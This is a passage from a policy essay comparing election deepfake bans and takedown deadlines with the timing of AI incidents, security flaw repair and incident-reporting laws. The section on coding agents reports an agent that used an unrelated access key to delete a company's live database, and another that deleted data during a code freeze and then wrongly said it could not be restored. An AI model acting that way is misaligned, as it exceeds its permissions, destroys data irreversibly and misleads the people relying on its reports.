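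This rule bans a technique rather than new accusations. It still allows a candidate to attack a rival on Friday night, and the rival to answer, as long as neither uses AI-made images or voices. The objection in *Mills v. Alabama* that a ban silences replies therefore mostly doesn't apply. However, a candidate who replays part of a fake to show what is wrong with it could be treated as republishing it.

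The word "new" is also ambiguous. A labelled AI video that a campaign posted on Wednesday can presumably stay online, but it is unclear from the text whether supporters may repost it on Saturday.

The ban is only partly a bright-line rule, because anyone can check the date but people often can't tell whether AI made a recording, as the fact-checkers in Slovakia found. The resolution deals with this by letting judges shift the burden of proof when technical difficulty makes it excessively hard for the complainant to prove manipulation. A judge may then, giving reasons, require the person responsible for the content to prove that it is lawful. That person must show how and at which stages AI was used, and that the information is true.

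Another provision shortens the response lag for copies of a post. Once a platform knows that an electoral court has ordered a post removed, it must also take down identical or substantially equivalent copies without waiting for a new order, or risk liability for them. Like the proposal to reuse Community Notes, this doesn't speed up the response to a fake when it first appears.

### What Article 19 and its partners objected to

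Researchers from the free-expression group Article 19 and two Brazilian organisations, IRIS and Aláfia Lab, welcomed much of the resolution but had doubts about both the ban and the shifted burden (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*). They presume that the court wanted to prevent a repeat of the fake Macri video in Buenos Aires. But in 2024 Brazil had already banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, at any time and even with the consent of the person shown. On a literal reading, that ban covered any AI-made image or voice of any person, living, dead or fictional. The new ban covers only candidates and public figures and lasts four days, so everything it forbids might already have been illegal.

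On a narrower reading, a deepfake had to look authentic, so the new ban would go further by also covering AI-made content that could fool nobody. Boselli and colleagues thought the court probably meant to forbid all such content as a precaution, including lawful and labelled material, but had not said so clearly.

Their objection to the shifted burden is more serious. A campaign could call a genuine recording AI-made and leave the other side to prove otherwise. Someone who trims a phone video at home keeps no technical log of the edits. Someone who reposts a clip may never have had the original, and many AI tools keep no record that a court could check. Detection software makes too many errors to settle the question on its own.

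Suppose that on the Friday before the vote, a waiter releases a real recording of a candidate agreeing to a bribe, and the candidate says AI made it. The waiter can hand over the phone and describe the evening, but an anonymous source would lose their anonymity by doing so, and a newspaper may be unwilling to name its source. Genuine recordings made in secret, which voters may most need, are therefore harder to defend than those made in public, which other cameras also caught.

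The rule has some protection against this abuse, because a judge must give reasons and the shift is optional. But a judge deciding on Saturday night has little time to find out whether manipulation really would be too hard to prove. In 2017, Macron's team passed off some genuine emails as fakes without relying on a rule like this.

### The court decides what a deepfake is

The court faced the question of what counts as a deepfake before the campaign's last days. Former president Jair Bolsonaro, under house arrest after being sentenced to 27 years for leading a coup attempt, could not attend his party's convention on 25 July. An AI-generated avatar with a synthetic voice spoke in his place and endorsed his son Flávio for president (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*). An alliance of left-wing parties, including President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's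 Workers' Party, asked the TSE to act against the video.

On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) explains that the ruling limited the word "deepfake" to content realistic enough to pass for a real recording. The court also held that the year-round deepfake ban applies only to electoral propaganda, and that streaming a party convention online doesn't automatically turn an endorsement made there into propaganda. According to AP's *Electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026), the majority treated the avatar's speech as part of a private event before the candidacy was official. The reports disagree about a separate vote of five to two, which Meio News says was on the propaganda point and AP says was on the definition.

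The ruling partly answers the complaint about overlap. AI cartoons and obvious parodies no longer count as deepfakes, so they are lawful for most of the campaign if they carry a label, but the four-day ban prohibits them near the vote. Unfortunately, because realistic fakes used as propaganda were already illegal, the ban mainly adds a restriction on the material least likely to deceive anyone.

The ban could still help in two ways. Earlier in the campaign, a platform has to judge whether a video is realistic enough to count as a deepfake. In the last days, it can remove any new AI-made video of a candidate without making that judgement, which should be quicker. The ban could also make voters more suspicious of late AI content, as a well-known cutoff for new accusations might. But both benefits depend on recognising AI-made content, and people can't recognise the fakes that matter most.

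In another case, on 14 August, the TSE (2026) distinguished criticism from false accusations of fact. Criticism expresses a value judgement or a rhetorical association, while a factual accusation alleges specific, verifiable conduct and so needs at least some basis in reality. This distinction protects much satire, but it does not apply under the four-day ban. A labelled AI song in which a candidate's voice apologises for the price of beans would be unlawful on the Friday before the vote, even if it was plainly a joke.

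### October 2026: what the courts and platforms did

Brazil voted on 4 October, and the two leading presidential candidates, Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, advanced to the 25 October run-off. The TSE does not seem to have published a count of removals under the four-day ban. The available evidence comes from individual court orders and outside monitoring, and most of it concerns other rules.

The fullest monitoring covered paid advertising. Brazil bans paid election advertising online from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, and requires platforms to keep candidates' official accounts out of their recommendations, with some exceptions. NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, searched the platforms' advertising libraries and watched their recommendations around the first round. Cardoso (2026), in *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação,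 diz estudo*, reported what it found:

| Platform | Apparent breaches |
|---|---|
| Meta's platforms | 568 advertisements |
| Kwai | 18 advertisements active on voting day |
| Google | 1 advertisement |
| TikTok | 18 recommended videos from seven candidates |
| YouTube | 17 recommended videos from six candidates |
| Instagram | No recommended candidate videos |

NetLab also found six advertisements on Meta's platforms that imitated the TSE and told people they could vote by phone or from home. Some led to websites that asked for the visitor's taxpayer number. Meta replied that the sample did not reflect the scale of its work, and Google said that a single advertisement showed its safeguards had worked.

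Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these numbers without knowing how many advertisements the companies blocked, but they still suggest that the AI ban will be hard to enforce. A company that sells an advertisement knows who bought it, what it shows and when it runs, so a date-based ban on paid advertisements should be about the easiest election rule to enforce. A ban on AI-made posts should be harder to enforce, because anyone can post them for free and the platform has to work out how they were made.

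The closest thing to a count of AI removals comes from TikTok, which said it took down 348,963 videos in Brazil between June and September for breaking its rules on elections, disinformation and misleading AI content. But that total combines all three categories, ends before the vote and reflects TikTok's own policies.

Before the run-off, the court relied mostly on orders against particular posts and people. On 21 October its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended 20 posts attacking Lula, including some by Flávio Bolsonaro and three members of Congress, and barred them from reposting the material. Lula's campaign had complained of a coordinated effort to share deepfakes, according to Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026). The complaint named 32 accounts with 1.4 million followers between them. The order came a day before the four-day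 ban began, so it must have been based on the rules that apply throughout the campaign.

Brito (2026), in *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de republicar conteúdos removidos*, reported on 19 October that two of Bolsonaro's best-known supporters online, the congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal, could not repost content the court had removed. By 24 October, the court had barred both men from publishing false content until the election. *TSE proíbe Nikolas e Marçal de publicarem conteúdo falso até a eleição* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported a fine of R$100,000, about US$20,000, which applied to each post, according to Morales (2026) in *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*. The court justified acting in advance by citing earlier rulings about the two men's posts.

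Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) also made Meta and X report on Nikolas and Marçal every six hours and limited how far the platforms could recommend the pair's posts, as Grandi (2026) wrote in *TSE exige relatórios da Meta e do X sobre Nikolas e Marçal*. A successful misleading post on X takes about six hours to get half of its spread, so a false post that appeared just after one report might have reached that point before the next.

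These orders combined the two methods. They had a fixed end date and took effect before any new posts appeared, but they restricted only people with a record of breaches, and a fine still required somebody to find a post false. The threat of a fine may deter two famous politicians with money and careers to lose better than a removal would, but it would do nothing about an anonymous account. A person under such an order must also guess what a judge will call false, which could discourage true accusations in the last two days of a close race.

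There were signs of excessive caution too. *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* (Melo, 2026) reported a survey by the organisation CTRL+Z that had collected more than a thousand cases of restrictions and bans on Meta's platforms in October. It is unclear from these cases how many restrictions were mistaken or how many were related to AI. But Agência Brasil reported that in mid-October the court prohibited Meta from restricting the delivery of posts involving Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. Within about a week, the court had told platforms to limit the reach of some political posts and to stop limiting the reach of others.

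### South Korea's 90 days

South Korea's ban is much longer, covering the last 90 days before an election. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since 29 January 2024, bans making or sharing AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in that period if it is hard to distinguish from reality. Such content is allowed before the 90 days if it is labelled, but a label is no defence during them. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about US$35,000).

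The National Election Commission detected 129 violations in the first three weeks. It asked platforms to delete 388 items before the parliamentary election of 10 April 2024, or about five a day, and about 10,500 before the presidential election of 3 June 2025, or about 175 a day. The ban could not run for its full length in either election, because the law was new in 2024 and the 2025 vote took place only 60 days after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol.

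These figures show that an election authority can find AI-made content in large quantities, but not that the ban deterred anyone. The jump probably occurred both because people made far more deepfakes as the tools improved and because the commission became better at finding them. The figures also don't show how many people saw an item before the commission requested its deletion, since a fake it finds after two days counts the same as one it finds in ten minutes.

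Like Italy's long poll ban, this ban is hard to defend as a way to allow time for checking. It makes more sense as a way to keep realistic AI impersonation out of campaigns altogether, and a long ban also covers early voters. But the longer a ban lasts, the more it restricts campaigns. Under this one, a small party that can't afford a studio can't use an avatar of its own candidate at any point in the campaign, even with the candidate's consent and a label throughout. Brazil's four-day ban is much less restrictive.

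### A judge in 48 hours, a platform in three

A French law of December 2018 lets candidates, parties, prosecutors and others with an interest ask a judge to stop the online spread of a misleading factual claim, which must be proved false. The judge has 48 hours to rule. The procedure is available from three months before the month of a national or European election until the vote is over. President Macron had promised the law after leaks late in his own campaign.

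The conditions are strict. The claim has to be misleading and able to distort the vote, and its spread has to be deliberate, massive, and either artificial or automated. France's Constitutional Council added that the claim's falsity and the risk to the vote must both be obvious, and that opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations don't qualify.

The best-known attempt to use the procedure failed. On 1 May 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked a Paris hospital during a demonstration. Videos soon suggested that the demonstrators had gone into the grounds to escape the police. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked a Paris court to order Twitter to remove the tweet before that month's European election. On 17 May the court refused. It found that the minister had exaggerated, but that demonstrators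 had entered the grounds and there was no proof that bots or paid promotion had spread the tweet. The procedure seems to have succeeded rarely, if ever.

The conditions that protect free speech probably explain this. They exclude most of what politicians say, which is exaggerated more often than invented. They would probably also have excluded the fake recording in Slovakia, which a real former member of parliament did much to spread.

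The judge's 48-hour deadline is also too long for a fake posted just before a vote. Even if someone files a complaint the minute the post appears, a judge who takes the full 48 hours will rule after almost all of the post's spread is over. If the post appears on the Friday evening before a Sunday vote, that ruling will come after the polls have closed.

India has set the shortest deadline. In May 2024, during the national election, its Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or an official notice. Platforms that miss the deadline can lose their protection from liability for what users post.

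India's three-hour deadline for removing a post starts when officials issue the order, not when the post goes up. If a candidate takes three hours to notice a fake and officials take another three to issue the order, the platform could remove it nine hours after it was posted and still meet the deadline. If the fake spread like misleading posts on X, which have a half-life of 6.25 hours, 63% of its spread would be over by then.

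A three-hour deadline also leaves a platform almost no time to question the order. The company may be sued if it wrongly keeps a post but will only annoy a user if it wrongly removes one, so the safe choice is to remove everything it is ordered to. In France a judge examines the claim before ordering a removal. In India a government notice can be enough, which is faster but gives the party in power a tool against its critics. A critic who wins an appeal the following week has still lost the chance to make the argument before the vote.

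### Why American courts resist both methods

Texas and California passed the first US laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Most of the state laws that followed apply only for a set time before a vote, such as 60 days before a general election in Colorado and 90 in Michigan. Most also allow labeled deepfakes, but Minnesota's ban has no exception for them.

California went furthest in 2024. One new law, AB 2839, banned deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the 120 days before an election and allowed anyone who received it to sue. The law permitted parody only if it was labeled. A second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report.

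In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-made copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it without mentioning that it was a parody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that such a video should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills restricting AI-made election content on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

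Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, a month before the presidential election. He accepted that deepfakes posed real risks, but found that the law covered far more than lies that cause legally recognised harm, and that people could answer deceptive videos with speech of their own. The labelling rule didn't save the law, because the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video and would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment, and AB 2655 because a federal statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

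California's ban had the drawbacks of both a timed ban and case-by-case review. It restricted speech for four months, but a court still had to decide whether a video was deceptive, whether it was likely to hurt the candidate and what its maker knew, so the ban saved little time. AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to act, which was also too long for a fake released just before the vote.

Kohls had less success against Minnesota's law, which a federal appeals court refused to block in 2025. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. It found that the law did not threaten Kohls, because he labelled his videos as parody, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for an emergency order.

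Courts have been just as strict about attempts to decide quickly whether a claim is true. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to put up a billboard in Ohio accusing the congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus said this was false. His lawyer threatened the billboard company, which then refused to display the message, and on 4 October Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against false statements in campaigns.

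Ohio had designed its procedure for speed. When a complaint came close to an election, a panel of the commission held a preliminary hearing within a few days. In this case the panel found, by two votes to one, probable cause that the group had broken the law. The full hearing had not taken place by election day, 2 November. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the statement was false.

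The group challenged the law, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck it down in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016). Timing was one of the court's main reasons. Nothing guaranteed a final decision before the vote, so voters might not learn the truth in time, but a preliminary finding could come early enough to damage the accused. The law also had no good way to screen out frivolous complaints, covered trivial falsehoods as well as important ones, and could apply to companies that only carried the message, like the billboard owner.

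The ruling exposes a problem with any fast procedure, which is that a complaint about a false advertisement can itself be false, and the complainant chooses when to file it. If Gratton and colleagues are right that dishonest senders wait until nobody has time to check, dishonest complainants should do the same. A procedure that opens cases quickly and closes them slowly rewards this, because a baseless complaint filed a week before the vote produces a headline about an official investigation, and the accused isn't cleared until after the vote.

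American law still leaves room for some narrower rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states could forbid messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. Courts would probably uphold a ban on advertisements like the Brazilian ones that offered voting by phone. An official would have to determine that an advertisement was false, but could do so in minutes by checking the election timetable. It is less certain that a state could ban fake announcements that a candidate has withdrawn, though they are almost as easy to check.

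### Which mistakes each rule makes

A timed ban on AI-made content mostly goes wrong by removing things that harm nobody, such as labelled satire. With automatic enforcement it also removes real recordings, and in numbers that can be surprisingly large. Suppose people post 100,000 new videos of candidates during a four-day ban, of which AI made 2,000. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-made videos and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones would produce these results:

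| | AI-made | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Videos posted | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 |

Nearly three quarters of the flagged videos would be real. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of real videos, it would still take down 490 of them, about a fifth of everything it flagged. Human review would fix many of these mistakes, but it would take time that the ban was meant to save. Shifting the burden of proof would make matters worse, because the people behind those 490 videos would have to prove before the vote that their recordings were genuine.

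If the judge is careful, removal orders leave satire alone but miss most late fakes. The Argentine judges acted quickly enough against the Macri video, but they could check it against official records, which nobody could do with a recording of a private conversation. If the authority isn't careful, as may happen under a three-hour deadline, a removal order can suppress a true story just as a ban can. It can also do so more selectively, because someone chooses which stories to complain about, whereas a timed ban applies to every party's AI videos.

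The strongest response to late fakes is probably a short ban on only realistic AI impersonation, with an exception for labelled parody, plus a fast procedure for a few claims that officials can check from their own records, such as who is standing and how to vote. The exception would weaken the ban a little, since people can crop out the label and repost the clip, but that seems better than forbidding every AI joke about a politician in the days when people pay most attention to politics.

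No version of these rules does much about private messages. Brazil's resolution exempts messages sent by consent, privately or in closed groups, from its rules on electoral propaganda. The exemption protects ordinary conversation, but it lets a fake voice message pass lawfully from one family group to the next all weekend after every public copy is gone. People who receive it there are also less likely to see a correction, because fact-checkers can't reply to a message they don't know exists.

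## How AI incidents differ from elections

Brazil's four-day ban could start at 5pm on a Thursday only because the polls were scheduled to close that Sunday. Most AI incidents, meaning events in which the use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, have no date known in advance.

A blackout relies on five features of elections. People know the date in advance, so the restriction can start before the harm. The dangerous period is short, so the restriction can be short. Officials can recognise the conduct they want to stop, such as publishing a poll. They know most of the parties and broadcasters involved and can fine them. Once people have voted, a falsehood can no longer change the result, so the restriction can end.

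The table compares elections with two kinds of AI incident and with two events that are more like elections because someone sets their dates.

| Feature | Election | AI-assisted intrusion | Agent deleting data | Release of an AI model | Publication of a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Short period of danger | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recognisable conduct | Mostly | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
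| Known actors | Mostly | Rarely | Yes | Yes | The finder, but not the attackers |
| Danger falls afterwards | Yes | No such moment | No such moment | No, it begins | No, it rises at first |

Unlike elections, AI incidents have no scheduled date, but an event can still trigger a restriction, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a steep fall. This works only if somebody notices the event in time.

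### Intruders who need minutes

Security companies use "breakout time" to mean how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they break into to another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

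Some criminals specialise in breaking into computer systems and then pass their access to another group. The median time before that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's security business Mandiant. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. However, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

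AI explains only part of this speed. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and blamed most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. AI's role has grown since then. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software originally written for authorised tests of an organisation's defences to guide AI agents through the steps of an attack.

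*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing the NCSC's post, that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit is new. But agents search for them exhaustively and cheaply, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In an example from Argentina, described in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an attacker named a healthcare organisation and asked an AI model to find a way in, without saying how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database.

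Defenders are much slower. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Fourteen days is almost 700 times as long as an average breakout. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

That comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because spies often stay quiet on purpose and do their damage slowly. AI-assisted attacks may also be easier to notice. The NCSC found them noisy, since an agent that tries everything leaves many traces, but it warned that future tools might be stealthier.

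A blackout could do almost nothing about cyberattacks, because attackers choose when to strike and breaking into computers is already illegal all year. Recognising an attack while it is happening is difficult. An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee logging in, and one who uses a testing tool may look like a tester. Identifying the attacker is harder still. Johnson reports that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, so investigators can't recognise a group by its usual tools.

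### The backlog of flaws awaiting repair

Defenders use AI too, and it lets them find flaws much faster than they can fix them. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

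VulnCheck's more critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. It also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair, though it is still small.

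One reason for the delay is that people have to check the results. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company called human validation its bottleneck. Something similar happened with Community Notes, where AI made writing notes faster but people still had to rate them.

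Anthropic's solution was partly to let maintainers do the checking. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they then have to find out whether each one is true. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as false alarms, about three quarters of those he had decided on. He confirmed six as minor, and nine were still waiting.

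Anthropic's own figure is far better. Cornelißen reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked counted as valid. But "valid" here includes duplicates and problems that maintainers don't intend to fix, and the firms checked only a sixth of all findings. One project can't establish a general error rate either, especially one whose code so many people have already examined.

AI could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to patch six serious, complicated flaws. The patches rarely closed every route to an attack while leaving the program's behavior otherwise unchanged. Newer models have since replaced both, and simpler flaws should be easier to patch, so the result mainly explains why engineers were still checking AI-written patches in mid-2026.

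So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws in this backlog. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. As of early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's warning three weeks later is consistent with this, because the attacks it described used old weaknesses.

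Old flaws last because organisations are slow to patch them, even when they know that attackers are using them. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch such flaws. Somebody has already verified the danger of a flaw known to be exploited, so the remaining delay is almost all response lag.

### Nine seconds, and a freeze that failed

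In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its login details didn't work. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

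The volume also held the backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old, so it had to help customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway recovered the data from its own copies within days, but until then nobody at PocketOS knew whether the loss was permanent.

An earlier case involved something very like a blackout. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Companies often impose one before a launch or a holiday, when a mistake would be expensive or few engineers would be around to fix it. During the freeze the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then sent Lemkin messages saying, incorrectly, that he could not restore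 the data.

A code freeze has nearly everything a blackout needs. It is short, its dates are known, and its rule, "change nothing", is clear. Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Election authorities have a similar problem with people who post anonymously and don't fear a fine. But a company can remove the ability to break the rule, which an election authority can't do. Replit responded by separating its agent's development databases from live ones. Railway changed the command that the PocketOS agent had used, so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

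Delaying a deletion gives the owner time to scrutinise it, even though nobody knew when a mistake would happen. This works because software can detect a deletion command without judging why someone sent it, and because the company knows which agents it runs. Deleting a live database is so rare that the company can require human approval year-round, a rule that would be intolerable for political speech.

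A rule that makes an AI agent ask permission before dangerous actions works only for the actions someone thought to list. If the list covers only deletion, for example, an agent can still ruin a database by filling it with wrong values. And if an agent asks permission for a hundred harmless actions a day, the person approving them will probably stop reading the requests.

### What the legal deadlines require

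Several new laws set deadlines for responding to AI harms, but most of the deadlines are for telling an authority.

| Law or code | What it requires | Deadline | Counted from | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | January 2026 |
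| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Learning of the incident | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | December 2027 in practice |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories report serious incidents involving their most powerful models | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Learning that the model was involved | August 2025 |
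| US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove intimate images, real or AI-made, published without consent | 48 hours | A valid request | May 2026 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Article 73 formally applied from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The code of practice is one voluntary way for developers to meet legal duties that began in August 2025 and that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

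Every reporting deadline starts when the company learns of an incident. If a developer takes 14 days to notice an intrusion, like the median victim in Mandiant's investigations, and then uses all five days that the code allows, the authority hears about it on day 19. The thief may have taken the data on day one. A shorter deadline would help only a little, because it would reduce only the five days.

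A report also doesn't stop anything by itself. California's law requires the developer to inform the state, but doesn't let the office that receives the report shut a model down. Article 73 goes further by requiring the company to investigate and plan how to correct the problem, and by giving the national authority seven days after the report to take appropriate measures. For an ordinary serious incident, up to 22 days can still pass between the company becoming aware of it and the authority acting.

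Reports are more useful for protecting the next victim. An authority that receives similar reports from two companies can warn a third, and an investigation may find a fault that many products share. A report on day 15 is far better than none for this purpose. A company that must report within two days may not yet know what went wrong, so the EU code accepts a basic first report and requires fuller ones later.

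These laws would probably not have required a report about PocketOS or Lemkin's database. SB 53, for example, covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make such a catastrophe more likely. A small company's lost bookings are far below those thresholds. The thresholds are reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but they mean authorities may never learn of small failures that could be early signs of a larger one.

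The Take It Down Act is different because it requires a platform to remove the harmful material, but almost all of an image's spread could be over within the 48 hours it allows, the same time France gives its judges. Late removal is still worth much more here than in an election, where votes can't be taken back, because the person in the picture is harmed again each time someone new sees it, and old images can resurface for years. The procedure works better for single images than for mass production like that done with the chatbot Grok in January 2026.

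### When someone sets the date

A few dangerous moments in AI have a date set in advance, most clearly the release of a new model. The developer knows the date, fully controls the release and is easy to identify. It can also postpone the release if testers need more time, whereas an election normally can't be postponed. California already requires developers to publish information about a powerful new model, including any assessment of catastrophic risks, no later than its release.

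An election blackout can end after the vote because the danger has mostly passed, but most of the danger from an AI model begins when it is released. More people use the model each week, and some of them look for ways to misuse it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw it or restrict who may use it, as Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start. If the company lets people download the model, it can't get the copies back, so extra days of testing are worth more before such a release than after it.

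Developers may be tempted to cut that testing short. Like the weaker share-selling companies in Gratton and colleagues' study, a developer that doubts its model's safety has a reason to hurry, but so does one with a good model and a rival about to launch. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, so a minimum testing period for everyone would be fairer than assuming that any developer in a hurry doubts its model's safety.

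The publication of a software flaw is another dated event, and it already has a kind of blackout. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and agrees not to publish it for a set time, often 90 days, so that the maintainer can write a patch. Many researchers then wait a little longer while people install the patch. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy lets the company shorten that extra wait if the details are already public or if publishing would help defenders against attacks in progress, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install or the flaw affects unusually many systems.

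This arrangement avoids the problem in *Mills v. Alabama* because it keeps the dangerous information secret while leaving the maintainer free to work on the remedy. It also binds very few people, all of whom have a reason to cooperate. But AI may be making the secret harder to keep. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some of the increase may come from Anthropic updating its ledger in batches. But if other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers presumably can too.

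Attackers rush to exploit software flaws after publication. CrowdStrike found that, among flaws with published working attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Pogorelec (2026) reported similar third-quarter figures from the security company Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

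Exploitation looks much slower in a longer record. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 entries in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Only about 23% were added within a week of the flaw's publication, and 47% were added more than a year after it. Some of the delay comes from how the catalogue is compiled, because the government started it in 2021 and added many older flaws, and attackers can use a flaw for months before officials confirm it. Both patterns can also be true, because attackers can rush to use a new flaw and then keep using it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

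So defenders can use the date of publication to decide when to be ready, but not when they can relax. The date doesn't help when attackers find the flaw first. Kutscher estimated that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before a patch existed.

### If most AI harm is slow

Fast-moving incidents may account for only a small share of the harm that AI does. A hiring program that gives older applicants slightly lower scores harms each of them a little, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of applications. People may slowly lose skills that they leave to AI, or come to depend on a chatbot for company. A quick response in the first hour could not prevent most of the harm in any of these cases.

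If slow harms account for most of the total, faster alerts and emergency powers are a poor use of a regulator's time. Like the harms from asbestos, they leave plenty of time to act, but somebody has to measure them and then do something. That requires access to companies' data, regular audits and studies that follow people for years. Lawsuits would often fail for one of the reasons Shavell gave, because a rejected applicant can rarely trace the decision to the program. Temporary restrictions would be especially unsuitable, because a three-month limit on a product whose effects take five years to measure would expire before the regulator knew whether to renew it.

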